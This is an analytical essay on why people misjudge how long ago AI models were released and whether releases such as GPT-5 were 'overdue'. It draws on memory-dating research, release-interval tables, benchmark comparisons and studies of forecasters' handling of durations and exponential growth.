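Rubin and Baddeley showed that telescoping can appear even if people's dating errors aren't biased in either direction. They explained that people remember recent events better, that their errors grow as events get older, and that they can mistakenly date earlier events to the period in question but can't do this with future events.

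For example, suppose a laboratory has released one model a month for a year, and a journalist lists the models from the last six months. He dates the two newest correctly. He dates each older model correctly half the time, two months too early a quarter of the time, and two months too late a quarter of the time. The models from seven and eight months ago each have a one-in-four chance of getting onto his list, and those from five and six months ago have the same chance of being left off.

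On average the list contains two wrong dates, and 1.5 of them are too recent. A reader who checked the list would conclude that the journalist tends to date models too recently, although he is equally likely to err in either direction. If his errors grow with the age of the model, still older models will get onto the list, making it too long. Anyone who counts releases this way will overestimate how often the laboratory releases models and expect the next one too soon.

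The limits of a period can also produce errors towards its middle, the direction Rubin and Baddeley found for the colloquia. Nobody can place last month's release in the future, so any mistake about its date makes it too old. Someone who knows that GPT-4 came after ChatGPT can't date it before November 2022, so their larger mistakes will make it too recent. This boundary explanation assumes that people have some memory of the date, but that the limits cut off some of the possible errors.

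People who don't know the date at all may also aim for the middle of the period on purpose because that is the safest guess, which gives much the same pattern of errors. The accessibility principle is easier to tell apart from guessing towards the middle, because it implies that a little-known event should seem too old wherever it falls in the period. If people guess towards the middle, a little-known event from the start of the period should seem too recent, as Rockefeller's resignation did.

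In the most direct test of boundaries and guessing, 200 people in four groups dated the same 64 news events and rated how much they knew about each. The groups had different limits on how old an event could be. Across all answers, forward telescoping was weaker in groups with an older limit, as the boundary explanation requires. When the psychologists removed the guesses, however, the limits no longer affected forward telescoping, and backward telescoping shrank greatly.

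So guessing seems to account for much of the backward telescoping, but forward telescoping needs another explanation. Accessibility is one candidate. The psychologist Simon Kemp suggested another, that people date an event by linking it to a similar one whose date they know. Recent events come to mind more easily, so the known event will tend to be too recent, which makes the estimate too recent as well.

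People who publicly call an AI release overdue are usually not guessing about dates. If backward telescoping comes mainly from people who hardly know the event, it may affect casual readers of AI news but have little effect on professionals, though nobody has tested this.

### How distant an event feels

Zauberman, Levav and colleagues (2009) argued in *1995 Feels So Close Yet So Far* that an event feels more distant when people can easily think of many later events connected with it, which they called event markers. Unconnected events from the same period should not have this effect.

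In three studies, Zauberman and colleagues found that events with more markers felt more distant, regardless of how memorable, emotional or important the events were, or when people estimated they had happened. A person can therefore date two events to the same month and still feel that one is more distant, so the effect can't be ordinary telescoping.

Ben Bernanke took office as chairman of the US Federal Reserve on 1 February 2006, and the singer Britney Spears shaved her head on 16 February 2007 (Medical Xpress, 2010). Bernanke's appointment led to a long series of interest-rate decisions and bank rescues, while the haircut had few consequences that most people could name. If Zauberman and colleagues are right, the appointment should feel more than a year older than the haircut.

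Markers are harder to identify for AI. In one version of the paper's abstract, they need only be later events "related to the target event", but another version defines them as events "precipitated by the target event". DeepSeek's R1 is probably a marker for o1 under either definition, since o1 set off the race to build reasoning models. GPT-5 may be a marker for GPT-4 only under the looser definition, since OpenAI would presumably have released something by August 2025 anyway. Under that definition, nearly every frontier release is a marker for the ones before it.

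*COVID Time*, by Han, Voichek and Zauberman, reports a June 2020 survey of Americans about 13 public events from the previous five months. Participants first estimated how many weeks and days had passed since each event they remembered, then rated how distant it felt from 1 to 15. The analysis covered 1,041 people who had been in quarantine at some point.

Felt distance mostly followed the calendar, with some large exceptions. The basketball player Kobe Bryant died 139 days before the survey, a week before the Super Bowl, the American football final. Yet his death felt clearly closer than the Super Bowl, scoring 10.86 against 12.44 (higher scores mean more distant). It felt about as close as St Patrick's Day, which came 51 days after he died. Participants also found his death the most memorable and emotional of the events.

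Most of the influence of memorability disappears, however, when the same event is compared across people. Each extra point of memorability on a nine-point scale made an event feel 0.12 points nearer on a 15-point scale. Someone who found an event extremely memorable would place it about one point nearer than someone who found it not memorable at all, a difference of roughly three weeks in this survey. For events a few months old, the effect of accessibility on felt distance is real but seems modest.

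Han and colleagues also found in their survey that people whose quarantine days had blurred together felt that past events were further away. This fits poorly with earlier research on markers, which suggested that a period of similar, uneventful days should make the events before it feel closer because it contains fewer things to remember. The main results stayed the same when the researchers controlled for estimated dates, so differences in how people dated the events don't explain why they felt more distant. What fills a period affects how long ago its beginning feels, but the number of memorable events can't be the whole explanation.

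### What the findings predict for an AI release

The table applies these findings to AI. Every entry is an inference.

| Finding | Release a few months old | Release a few years old | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy publicity makes details easy to recall | Seems more recent | Seems more recent, though the evidence is weaker for older events | Rating of how recent it is |
| People meet the model's name again and again | Seems to have come out earlier | Same | Remembered time of first appearance |
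| Telescoping varies with age | About right up to 100 days, then slightly too remote | Too recent after about three years | Estimated date |
| People guess towards the middle | Seems too remote | Seems too recent | Estimated date, mainly of little-known releases |
| Many connected releases follow | Feels more remote | Feels more remote | Felt distance only |

The predictions conflict even for a single release. DeepSeek's R1 got heavy publicity in January 2025, which should make it seem recent. But readers have seen its name many times since, which should lead them to date its first appearance earlier, and the many related models released since then should make it feel more distant. The experiments don't show which effect would be strongest, because each used a different scale and kind of event.

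Still, if people treat frontier releases as connected events, the research on markers predicts that six months should feel longer now than in early 2025. These releases now come more than twice as often as in the reasoning era, so six months that used to contain one or two now contain three or four. Someone might then feel that a lab has released nothing for ages while knowing exactly when its last model came out.

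We don't know whether that feeling affects forecasts. It would not affect a person who looks at the date and counts the months, but it might affect one who relies on a sense that "it has been a long time." According to *The Passage of Years*, no researchers had even systematically examined how telescoping relates to the subjective experience of time.

Telescoping could also make people wrongly think a model is overdue, by distorting two intervals in opposite directions. On 3 December 2026, GPT-4 was 1,360 days old, o1-preview was 812 and Claude Mythos Preview was 240. If people misdate AI releases the way Janssen and colleagues found they misdate news, they will think GPT-4 is more recent than it is and the other two are slightly older than they are. The 548 days between GPT-4 and o1-preview will then seem shorter than it was, and the 240-day wait for a rival to match Mythos Preview will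 seem longer than it has been. People who treat the first interval as normal, and assume a matching model becomes more likely the longer they wait, will then think the rival is late.

But this depends on the less well-established half of the pattern, backward telescoping of fairly recent events. It also can't apply to releases less than about 100 days old, because people date those correctly on average. Frontier releases are 51 days apart, so the newest one is usually too recent to be affected. The distortion is more likely to affect judgements about one laboratory's product cycle, or about how long rivals have taken to match a particular model.

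Results from news events may not carry over to product releases, partly because a release can have more than one date. A plane crash happens on one day, but a model such as Mythos Preview can reach employees, selected partners and the public months apart. Someone who seems to misdate a release by two months may be correctly remembering a different stage of it.

Model names also contain clues about timing that news events lack. Version numbers show that GPT-4 came before GPT-5, and DeepSeek put the day of release into the name R1-0528. These clues should reduce mistakes about order, and occasionally about dates.

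The people tested also differ from AI commentators. They were mostly students, patients or members of the public, whereas AI commentators follow their subject daily and have many more landmarks for dating events. Age may matter too, since *The Passage of Years* cites a finding that older people generally date events further back than younger people.

Finally, the experiments test unaided memory, whereas anyone writing about an AI release can look it up in a few seconds. Han and colleagues excluded about 9% of their remaining participants for looking up events online.

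## Public statements about AI releases checked against the calendar

No published survey or quiz appears to have asked people to date AI releases from memory. Pollsters have instead asked how much people have heard about AI products. In the week OpenAI launched GPT-4, 18% of 10,701 American adults said they had heard a lot about ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023). A quiz in Sherwood News' *Can you spot the real AI model names?* (2025) had readers separate real model names from invented ones.

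The alternative is to compare what people published about AI releases with the actual dates. GPT-5 is the best example because people argued for more than two years about when it would arrive.

### What people said about GPT-5

The day after OpenAI launched GPT-4, a user of the forecasting site Metaculus asked its members, *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023). About 1,200 people eventually took part.

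At first, forecasters expected a long wait for GPT-5. In May 2023, the crowd on the forecasting platform INFER gave OpenAI a 4% chance of releasing it that year (Frick, 2023, *INFER forecasters*). One forecaster put the chance at 1%, partly because almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just told Congress that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. The crowd's final forecast was 2% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*).

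In March 2024, Business Insider reported that OpenAI would probably release GPT-5 that summer. Users of Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, bet on the claim in *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* (2024). OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that summer. It released GPT-4o in May instead, and Marcus wrote in *GPT-4o hot take* that OpenAI had no GPT-5 "after 14 months of trying" and that each further day without a GPT-5-level model from any company was evidence of diminishing returns.

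On 20 December 2024, Seetharaman reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that the GPT-5 project was in trouble. According to an excerpt on the news site OODA Loop, OpenAI had been working on it for more than 18 months, and Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. A blogger replied in the Jabberwocking post *18 months is not an AI crisis* that major Windows releases routinely take twice as long.

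Early in 2025, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 might well not arrive that year (*AGI isn't coming in 2025*, 2025). OpenAI released it on 7 August. Two days later, Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" (*GPT-5*, 2025).

By then people already disagreed about what people had expected. In an online discussion a few months before the release, one commenter recalled that people in late 2023 had talked as if GPT-5 might be only months away. Another didn't believe it, because late 2023 was only about nine months after GPT-4. A third looked up old prediction markets, where bettors in the last three months of 2023 had given GPT-5 a 2% to 7% chance of arriving that year. At the start of 2024, their median date was September 2024, and they put the chance of a release before 2025 at 76%.

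So the first commenter was roughly right about the optimism, but it appears in the markets only for dates later in 2024. We can't tell from the markets what "people" were saying, because the users of a betting site are a small and unusual group.

### Was GPT-5 late?

The table shows the time between OpenAI's numbered models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covers the most recent model, which OpenAI first offered to a limited number of organisations.

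| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, 11 June 2018 | GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | 8.1 months |
| GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | 15.4 months |
| GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 33.5 months |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 28.8 months |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 12.9 months |

The Wall Street Journal described GPT-5 as behind schedule 21 months after GPT-4 came out. At the same point after GPT-3, OpenAI was still a year away from releasing GPT-4. If the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had been as long as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, GPT-5 would have come out on 28 December 2025. It came out 143 days earlier.

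But the previous interval has been a bad predictor throughout the series. Using it to predict the next release would have been off by seven months for GPT-3, 18 for GPT-4, five for GPT-5 and 16 for GPT-6. Other simple rules give very different answers. The first three intervals average 19 months, which would have put GPT-5 in October 2024 and made it almost ten months late. Those intervals also roughly doubled each time, and another doubling would have put GPT-5 in October 2028. A model therefore isn't "overdue" just because the last interval has passed, though there are too few cases to tell what the right interval was.

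Forecasters also expected GPT-6 later than it came. On a Metaculus question listed beside the one from H559, the median forecast for its release was 6 May 2027, with a range starting in November 2026. Only 15 people had answered, and OpenAI released the model eight months before their median date. Altman had told reporters in August 2025 that GPT-6 would come faster than GPT-5 had.

### Why people expected it sooner

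Marcus's "overdue" can just as well mean later than OpenAI and its partners had led people to expect, since he did not claim that 29 months was longer than usual. He has a strong case on that reading. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and presumably knew more than outsiders did, had expected GPT-5 in mid-2024, about a year before it came out. Marcus also notes that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had called the model imminent that summer.

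Faster investment was a second reason to discount the old interval. OpenAI had few serious competitors while developing GPT-4, and it kept the finished model for seven months before releasing it. After ChatGPT's success, it had far more money, and rivals that would overtake it if it waited. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* observes that companies then began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them. A forecaster who knew this in January 2024 could reasonably have expected a gap well under 33 months. The actual gap was shorter, though not by nearly as much as the markets had implied.

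At least one hint suggested a later release. In mid-2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said "PhD-level" models were 18 months away. Marcus, in *GPT-5… now arriving Gate 8, Gate 9, Gate 10*, read this as nearly confirming that GPT-5 would not come that year. Anyone who relied on her remark would have expected GPT-5 around the end of 2025, within days or weeks of the date projected from the previous release interval.

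People who began following AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 may have had a much shorter interval in mind. GPT-4 came out only 104 days later, and that was the only wait between major releases they had seen. Obsolete attributes the public's unrealistically high expectations to those two releases. No one has tested whether these newer followers expected GPT-5 sooner than people who remembered GPT-3.

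The interval a person thinks normal also determines how much a wait should worry them. Marcus is right that a wait is evidence of a slowdown. To see how strong the evidence was, suppose someone starts out 20% sure that progress has stalled, so that no GPT-5-level model will appear for years. If it hasn't stalled, the wait follows the Weibull law with shape 3 used earlier. After $t$ months without such a model, the chance of a stall becomes

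$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,S(t)},$$

where $S(t)$ is the probability of waiting at least that long when progress is normal.

| Mean wait if progress is normal | Chance of a stall, May 2024 (14 months) | Chance of a stall, December 2024 (21 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 33.5 months | 21% | 23% |
| 18 months | 26% | 45% |

Two people could agree on every release date and still disagree about whether AI progress had stalled, because they expected different intervals between releases. Someone who took GPT-4's interval as normal had learned almost nothing about a stall by May 2024, while someone who expected about 18 months, as the markets did, had good reason for concern by December.

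Marcus's "14 months of trying" is the exact time since GPT-4's release, but if Altman told Congress the truth, OpenAI began training GPT-5 no earlier than about November 2023, six months before Marcus wrote. The project itself was older, since the Wall Street Journal's figure of more than 18 months puts its start before late June 2023. In a later essay, Marcus counted from August 2022, when Altman showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates, which would make the figure 21 months. All of these are defensible ways to time the work, and none involves a mistaken date.

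### Which model counts as the next one

OpenAI chooses which model gets the next number, so the time between numbered models depends partly on branding. Marcus says his most deeply wrong prediction was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable.

The Wall Street Journal described the delayed project as GPT-5, code-named Orion. Two months later, in February 2025, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, according to Fortune (2025). On this account, the model people had been waiting for came out under another name. Some observers disagree and consider 4.5 the natural name, because the model seems to have used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier full-number steps had involved roughly a hundredfold increase.

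OpenAI announced o3 on the same day the Wall Street Journal published its report. Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5", and that the name would probably have seemed more deserved, given o3's large gains on difficult math, programming and science tests.

| Model taken as GPT-4's successor | Date | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14.0 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 18.0 |
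| o3, announcement | 20 December 2024 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 28.8 |

Whether a forecast was right can depend on which model counts as the expected release. In September 2024, Manifold users trading on *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave a 62% chance that OpenAI would release its expected flagship before March 2025. GPT-4.5 came out with one day to spare. But under the market's rules, a model with a different name counted only if OpenAI made clear that it was the one everybody had expected to be called GPT-5.

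The time between whole-number versions also leaves out the releases in between. In the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6, OpenAI released at least five intermediate versions, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. Counting version names is therefore enough to track OpenAI's product cycle, but tracking the pace of capability requires measuring capability.

### How the jump to GPT-5 compares with the jump to GPT-4

New Scientist reported that on many benchmarks, GPT-5 gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked the writer which benchmarks he meant, he gave two examples. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

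These figures are accurate but are a poor measure of pace, because no model could score more than 14 points above GPT-4 on MMLU. GPT-4 failed a third of the problems on HumanEval and GPT-5 failed about one in fifteen, a fivefold reduction in errors.

Epoch AI tried to make the comparison fairer by using different benchmarks for each jump, choosing tests that were widely cited at the time and that the earlier model found hard. It found dramatic gains both times. The choice of tests was subjective, as Epoch acknowledges, and picking tests that the old model did badly on guarantees room for improvement. However, the figures probably understate the jump to GPT-5, because Epoch had no results from the original GPT-4 for three of the tests and used later, improved versions of GPT-4 instead.

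Harder tests show progress that the older ones missed. Obsolete reports that GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5 solved 65%.

METR's time horizon, which measures task length, is the only metric in Epoch's comparison that covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. On METR's 2025 estimates, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Obsolete, a publication that otherwise argues against the idea of stagnation, concedes that a smaller multiple suggests a relative slowdown.

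Yet the second jump also took less time. The first was a 36-fold increase over 33.5 months, which is 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.5 months. The second was a 25-fold increase over 28.8 months, which is 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. The horizon therefore grew slightly faster per month between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the jump was smaller only because OpenAI released GPT-5 after a shorter interval. The estimates are too uncertain for such a small difference in pace to mean much, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

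### Many small steps

The lead on the ECI has changed much more often since GPT-4 held it for a year. Epoch AI counts 17 successive leaders between the end of February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by o1, lasted 98 days.

Some models took the lead by very small margins. After 61 days in first place, GPT-5 was overtaken by GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version from the same company that scored half a point higher. Epoch counts any increase, even one well within the margin of error, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it required a significant difference. It also ranks models by its latest scores, so people at the time might have named a different leader.

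Small steps can still add up quickly. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, released eight and a half months later, the frontier rose 11.3 points, although no single step exceeded 3.4. Suppose GPT-5 scored 25% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. The half-point step to GPT-5 Pro should raise the score to 27%, which few users would notice. The full 11.3-point gain should raise it to 77%.

Obsolete's main complaint about GPT-5's reviews is that they compared it with rivals a few months old, whereas reviewers had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Marcus called GPT-5 "barely better than last month's flavor of the month", xAI's Grok 4. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 2.9 points above Grok 4, released 29 days earlier, and about 24 points above GPT-4. Marcus's comparison is reasonable for a customer choosing between products, but it doesn't measure how far AI had come since GPT-4.

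In One Useful Thing's *Change blindness*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried to show how much AI had changed overall. The title is the psychological term for failing to notice changes in a scene. In August 2024 he repeated requests that he or others had made one or two years earlier. A request for an otter using wifi on a plane first produced a crude picture, later a realistic image, and then a short video. He also reused a Stanisław Lem story's challenge to write a six-line poem about a haircut in which every word begins with S. GPT-3 had produced nonsense that broke the rule, but Claude 3.5 met the challenge.

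Mollick chose the examples himself and showed one or two results for each, so they illustrate the change but don't measure it. Asterisk's *Growing Up Overnight* similarly gave the best models of different years identical prompts and relied on untrained readers' impressions.

Even Mollick thought that language models had "seemed a bit stuck at GPT-4 level since 2023", and ECI scores support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model when he wrote, scored four points higher than GPT-4, released 15 months earlier. That is a gain of about three points a year, compared with 14 a year since September 2024.

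### Why progress felt slow

The idea that people misdate releases has the least support. When writers mentioned how much time had passed, they were usually right. Marcus wrote early in 2025 that people had been awaiting GPT-5 "for nearly two years", which is correct, and Obsolete gave the two long intervals as 34 and 29 months. The errors are small and mostly look like rounding. *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* (Crouse, 2025) gave the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as two years, while The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* gave it as two and a half.

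This doesn't show that people remember AI releases well, because professional writers can check dates before publishing. Telescoping might still affect readers who don't check. The many releases after GPT-4 may also have acted as event markers, but these statements can't confirm either effect.

There is much better evidence for disappointed expectations, because people said so at the time. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025), an AI researcher called the model "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting", while accepting that it would be better than its predecessors. Altman had promised something like talking to an expert with a PhD, and had posted an image from a Star Wars film before the launch. The launch also went badly. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users objected to the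 new model's colder personality. Marcus says that on the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. But GPT-5 was the best model on the ECI from its release through the end of August.

Smaller visible steps probably also contributed. The turnover of the ECI lead shows that the steps were small, and the reviews show that people compared GPT-5 with recent rivals. There is no measurement of how fast the same people would have judged progress to be if they had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.

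Real slowdowns explain some of the earlier complaints. The ECI frontier did not rise during GPT-4's long lead, and the next few leading models improved on it only slightly. On GPT-4's first anniversary, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, predicted that the past 12 months would be the slowest for AI progress for quite some time (quoted by Willison). He was right on this measure, since the frontier rose about one point in that year and about 15 in the next.

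By August 2025, the case for a slowdown depended on the kind of progress considered. Newport argues in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that companies got diminishing returns from pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and turned to refining trained models for particular tasks. He thinks this raised scores on specific benchmarks without the large practical improvements of earlier years. Orion's troubles fit his claim about pretraining. His claim about practical improvements is harder to check, because he relies partly on Marcus's impression that companies did not find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024. GPT-5's results on difficult programming tests are evidence against that claim, at least for programmers.

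We can't tell from public remarks how common each explanation was. Marcus's phrase became famous because it was sharp and came from a prominent critic, while people who thought GPT-5 had arrived on time had little reason to write anything. Most of those who called it late also didn't say whether they were counting from GPT-4, a company's promise or a rumour. People who commented after the launch may have remembered the wait as longer because the model disappointed them. If GPT-5 had impressed everyone, they might not have remarked on the 29-month wait at all.

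## Studies of forecasters: handling dates, durations and growth rates

Someone who knows exactly when GPT-4 came out can still forecast the next release badly, because they also have to turn that date into a probability. Temporal numeracy, the skill of reasoning with dates, durations and rates, covers three kinds of calculation. The first is calendar arithmetic, such as working out that 130 days separate 12 September 2024 from 20 January 2025. The second is converting a probability from one period to another, so that a forecast for the next quarter agrees with one for the next year. The third is compounding, which applies whenever a quantity keeps doubling.

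No test appears to combine dates, durations and growth rates. *Assessing time knowledge in children aged 10 to 11 years* (Brace, Doran and colleagues, 2019) covers clock reading, dates and time intervals, but children acquire many of these skills by age ten, so most adult forecasters would presumably get nearly full marks. *Development and Validation of the Temporal Competency Test-5D* (2019) describes a validated test from research on time perception, but nobody seems to have compared its scores with forecasting records. The evidence therefore comes from studies of the separate skills, mostly of people forecasting politics.

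### Numeracy and forecasting records

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies began in 2011. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied the 743 participants who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average.

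The project used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is

$$(1-0.75)^2 + (0-0.25)^2 = 0.125.$$

Zero is perfect. Giving every possible outcome the same chance would have scored 0.53 on these questions, and the volunteers averaged 0.30.

They had also taken tests beforehand, including three numeracy questions. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with a forecaster's error, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. A negative correlation means people who scored higher made smaller errors.

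| Measure | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Raven's matrices, a test of finding patterns | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge, first and second year | −0.18, −0.20 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test, on resisting the obvious wrong answer | −0.15 |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
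| Numeracy | −0.09 |

On these figures, numeracy explains less than 1% of the differences in accuracy. But the test was far too easy, with 93%, 92% and 86% of participants answering the three questions correctly. Its reliability, a measure of how well the questions agree with one another, was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An unreliable test hides any real relationship. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together, and the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88:

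$$\frac{-0.09}{\sqrt{0.11 \times 0.88}} \approx -0.29.$$

The same correction changes the −0.23 for Raven's matrices to −0.29. A correction based on a reliability of 0.11 is little better than a guess, but it means the study can't rule out that numeracy matters as much as pattern-finding.

Other work hasn't settled the matter. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that better forecasters did well on measures of intelligence, including numeracy questions, but they don't separate the contribution of numeracy from that of the other measures. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used two later seasons of a tournament and again found that intelligence predicted accuracy.

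Mark Himmelstein then led a team at the Forecasting Research Institute that tried to identify good forecasters without a months-long tournament. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in accuracy, compared with about 41% for all the measures in Mellers and colleagues' best model. The 75% is for all the test's tasks combined, so it doesn't show how much of a forecaster's accuracy comes from being good with numbers, let alone with dates.

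The strongest correlation in the table, between how often forecasters revised their answers and how accurate they were, may have more to do with time. Mellers and colleagues found that the advantage of frequent revisers disappeared when they scored only each person's first forecast, and grew when they scored only the last. Frequent revisers therefore gain from what they do after their first forecast.

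Some of that gain could come just from adjusting forecasts as time passes. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within 109 days and, until it happens, is equally likely each day. If it hasn't happened by the halfway point, the chance that it will happen before the deadline is 11%. With 30 days left, it is 6%, so a forecaster who entered 20% on the first day and never revised it would be more than three times too high. Frequent revisers also read more news, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

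This matters for AI because most forecasting questions have a deadline. A long wait may make a release more likely in the coming month, but it also leaves less time before the deadline. A forecaster who considers only the first effect will keep the probability too high until the deadline.

### Three months or twelve

If an event has a 20% chance of happening in any three months, four such periods do not give it an 80% chance in a year. It has to fail to happen four times in a row for the year to pass without it, so with a constant hazard rate the chance is

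$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^{12/3} = 1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%.$$

The answer changes if the hazard isn't constant. The probability of the event within the year would be 54% under the falling-hazard distribution used earlier (Lomax, shape 2), and the event would be practically certain under the rising-hazard one (Weibull, shape 3). The only rule that holds in every case is that the longer window can't have the lower probability.

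The Good Judgment Project tested whether forecasters adjust at all for the length of time a question covers. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the researchers asked forecasters in 2012 how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall. They randomly assigned some to answer for the next three months and others for the next six. They ran the same experiment with superforecasters, their name for the most accurate 2% of participants each year.

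| Group | Within three months | Within six months | Six months, if the hazard stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The regular forecasters' answers imply that if Assad survived the first three months, he had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three, which hardly anyone would have defended. The superforecasters' answers imply a 15% chance in the first three months and, if he survived, an 11% chance in the next three, which is a reasonable view of a government that has survived a crisis. No individual saw both versions of the question, so the superforecasters can't have simply adjusted one answer to fit the other.

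The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had expected most people to ignore the time window in a forecasting question. He thought they would replace the difficult question with an easier one, weighing the reasons for and against Assad's fall, finding them about equal, and saying something near 50% without considering how soon. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, compares this to the mistake of thinking that a flood caused by an earthquake and a collapsing dam is more likely than a flood from any cause, which people make because the detailed version is a better story.

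AI news often includes reports that a laboratory is testing a new model. Such a report is a good reason to expect a release, but it is little help in predicting whether the release will come in May or September. People who base their probability only on how convincing the story is will overestimate the chance of a release within a short window and underestimate it for a long one. When the short window passes without a release, they may well call the model overdue.

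The Syrian question is an extreme case. On other questions, regular forecasters gave the longer window a somewhat higher probability, though still not high enough. The superforecasters' better result on the Syrian question also doesn't prove that attention to the window made them accurate. Assad stayed in power throughout 2012, so any low answer would have scored well. Anyone who ignored the window and said 15% for both periods would have beaten the superforecasters' 24% over six months.

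In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) list sensitivity to a question's scope, including its time window, among the skills superforecasters acquire. They credit this finding to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Their own experiments compared superforecasters with regular forecasters and undergraduates on other kinds of reasoning, such as updating a probability after a medical test. Superforecasters did at least as well as the others in every comparison, but none of the tasks varied the time window.

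Superforecasters can also predict events further ahead. Tetlock says that they assigned probabilities about as well 400 days before an outcome as regular forecasters did 80 days before. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a smaller advantage, with superforecasters more accurate at 300 days than regular forecasters at 100. Either advantage would help in predicting replication lags, which typically run to several months. But these are averages over questions about politics and economics, and superforecasters worked in teams that shared research, so handling durations well may explain only a little of the difference.

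### Underestimating growth

People also make the more systematic mistake of underestimating quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a short series of figures, such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to extend it. If the same growth continued, the index would reach about 22,000 after five more years. People's answers to such problems were usually much too low, and it was not unusual for two thirds of a group to give less than a tenth of the right value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

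In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found the same tendency in household finance. They define it as treating an exponential curve as straighter than it is. This bias leads people to underestimate both the interest rate on a loan with given repayments and the future value of their savings. More biased households borrowed more and saved less than less biased households that were similar in many other ways.

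One simple way to write the bias uses a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. If a quantity doubles every $d$ months, it will really grow by a factor of $2^{t/d}$ in $t$ months, but a biased person expects

$$2^{(1-\theta)t/d}.$$

A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Someone with $\theta = 0.5$ expects it to grow only 2.8-fold.

The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown roughly exponentially. Suppose the best model could handle half-hour tasks four months ago and can handle one-hour tasks today. If the length keeps doubling every four months, models will reach eight-hour tasks in a year. Someone who expects it to grow by half an hour every four months will predict that this takes more than four and a half years.

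Exponential growth bias should therefore make people expect a capability later than it is likely to come. It can't explain why somebody would call a release overdue, and it may partly offset other errors that do explain it.

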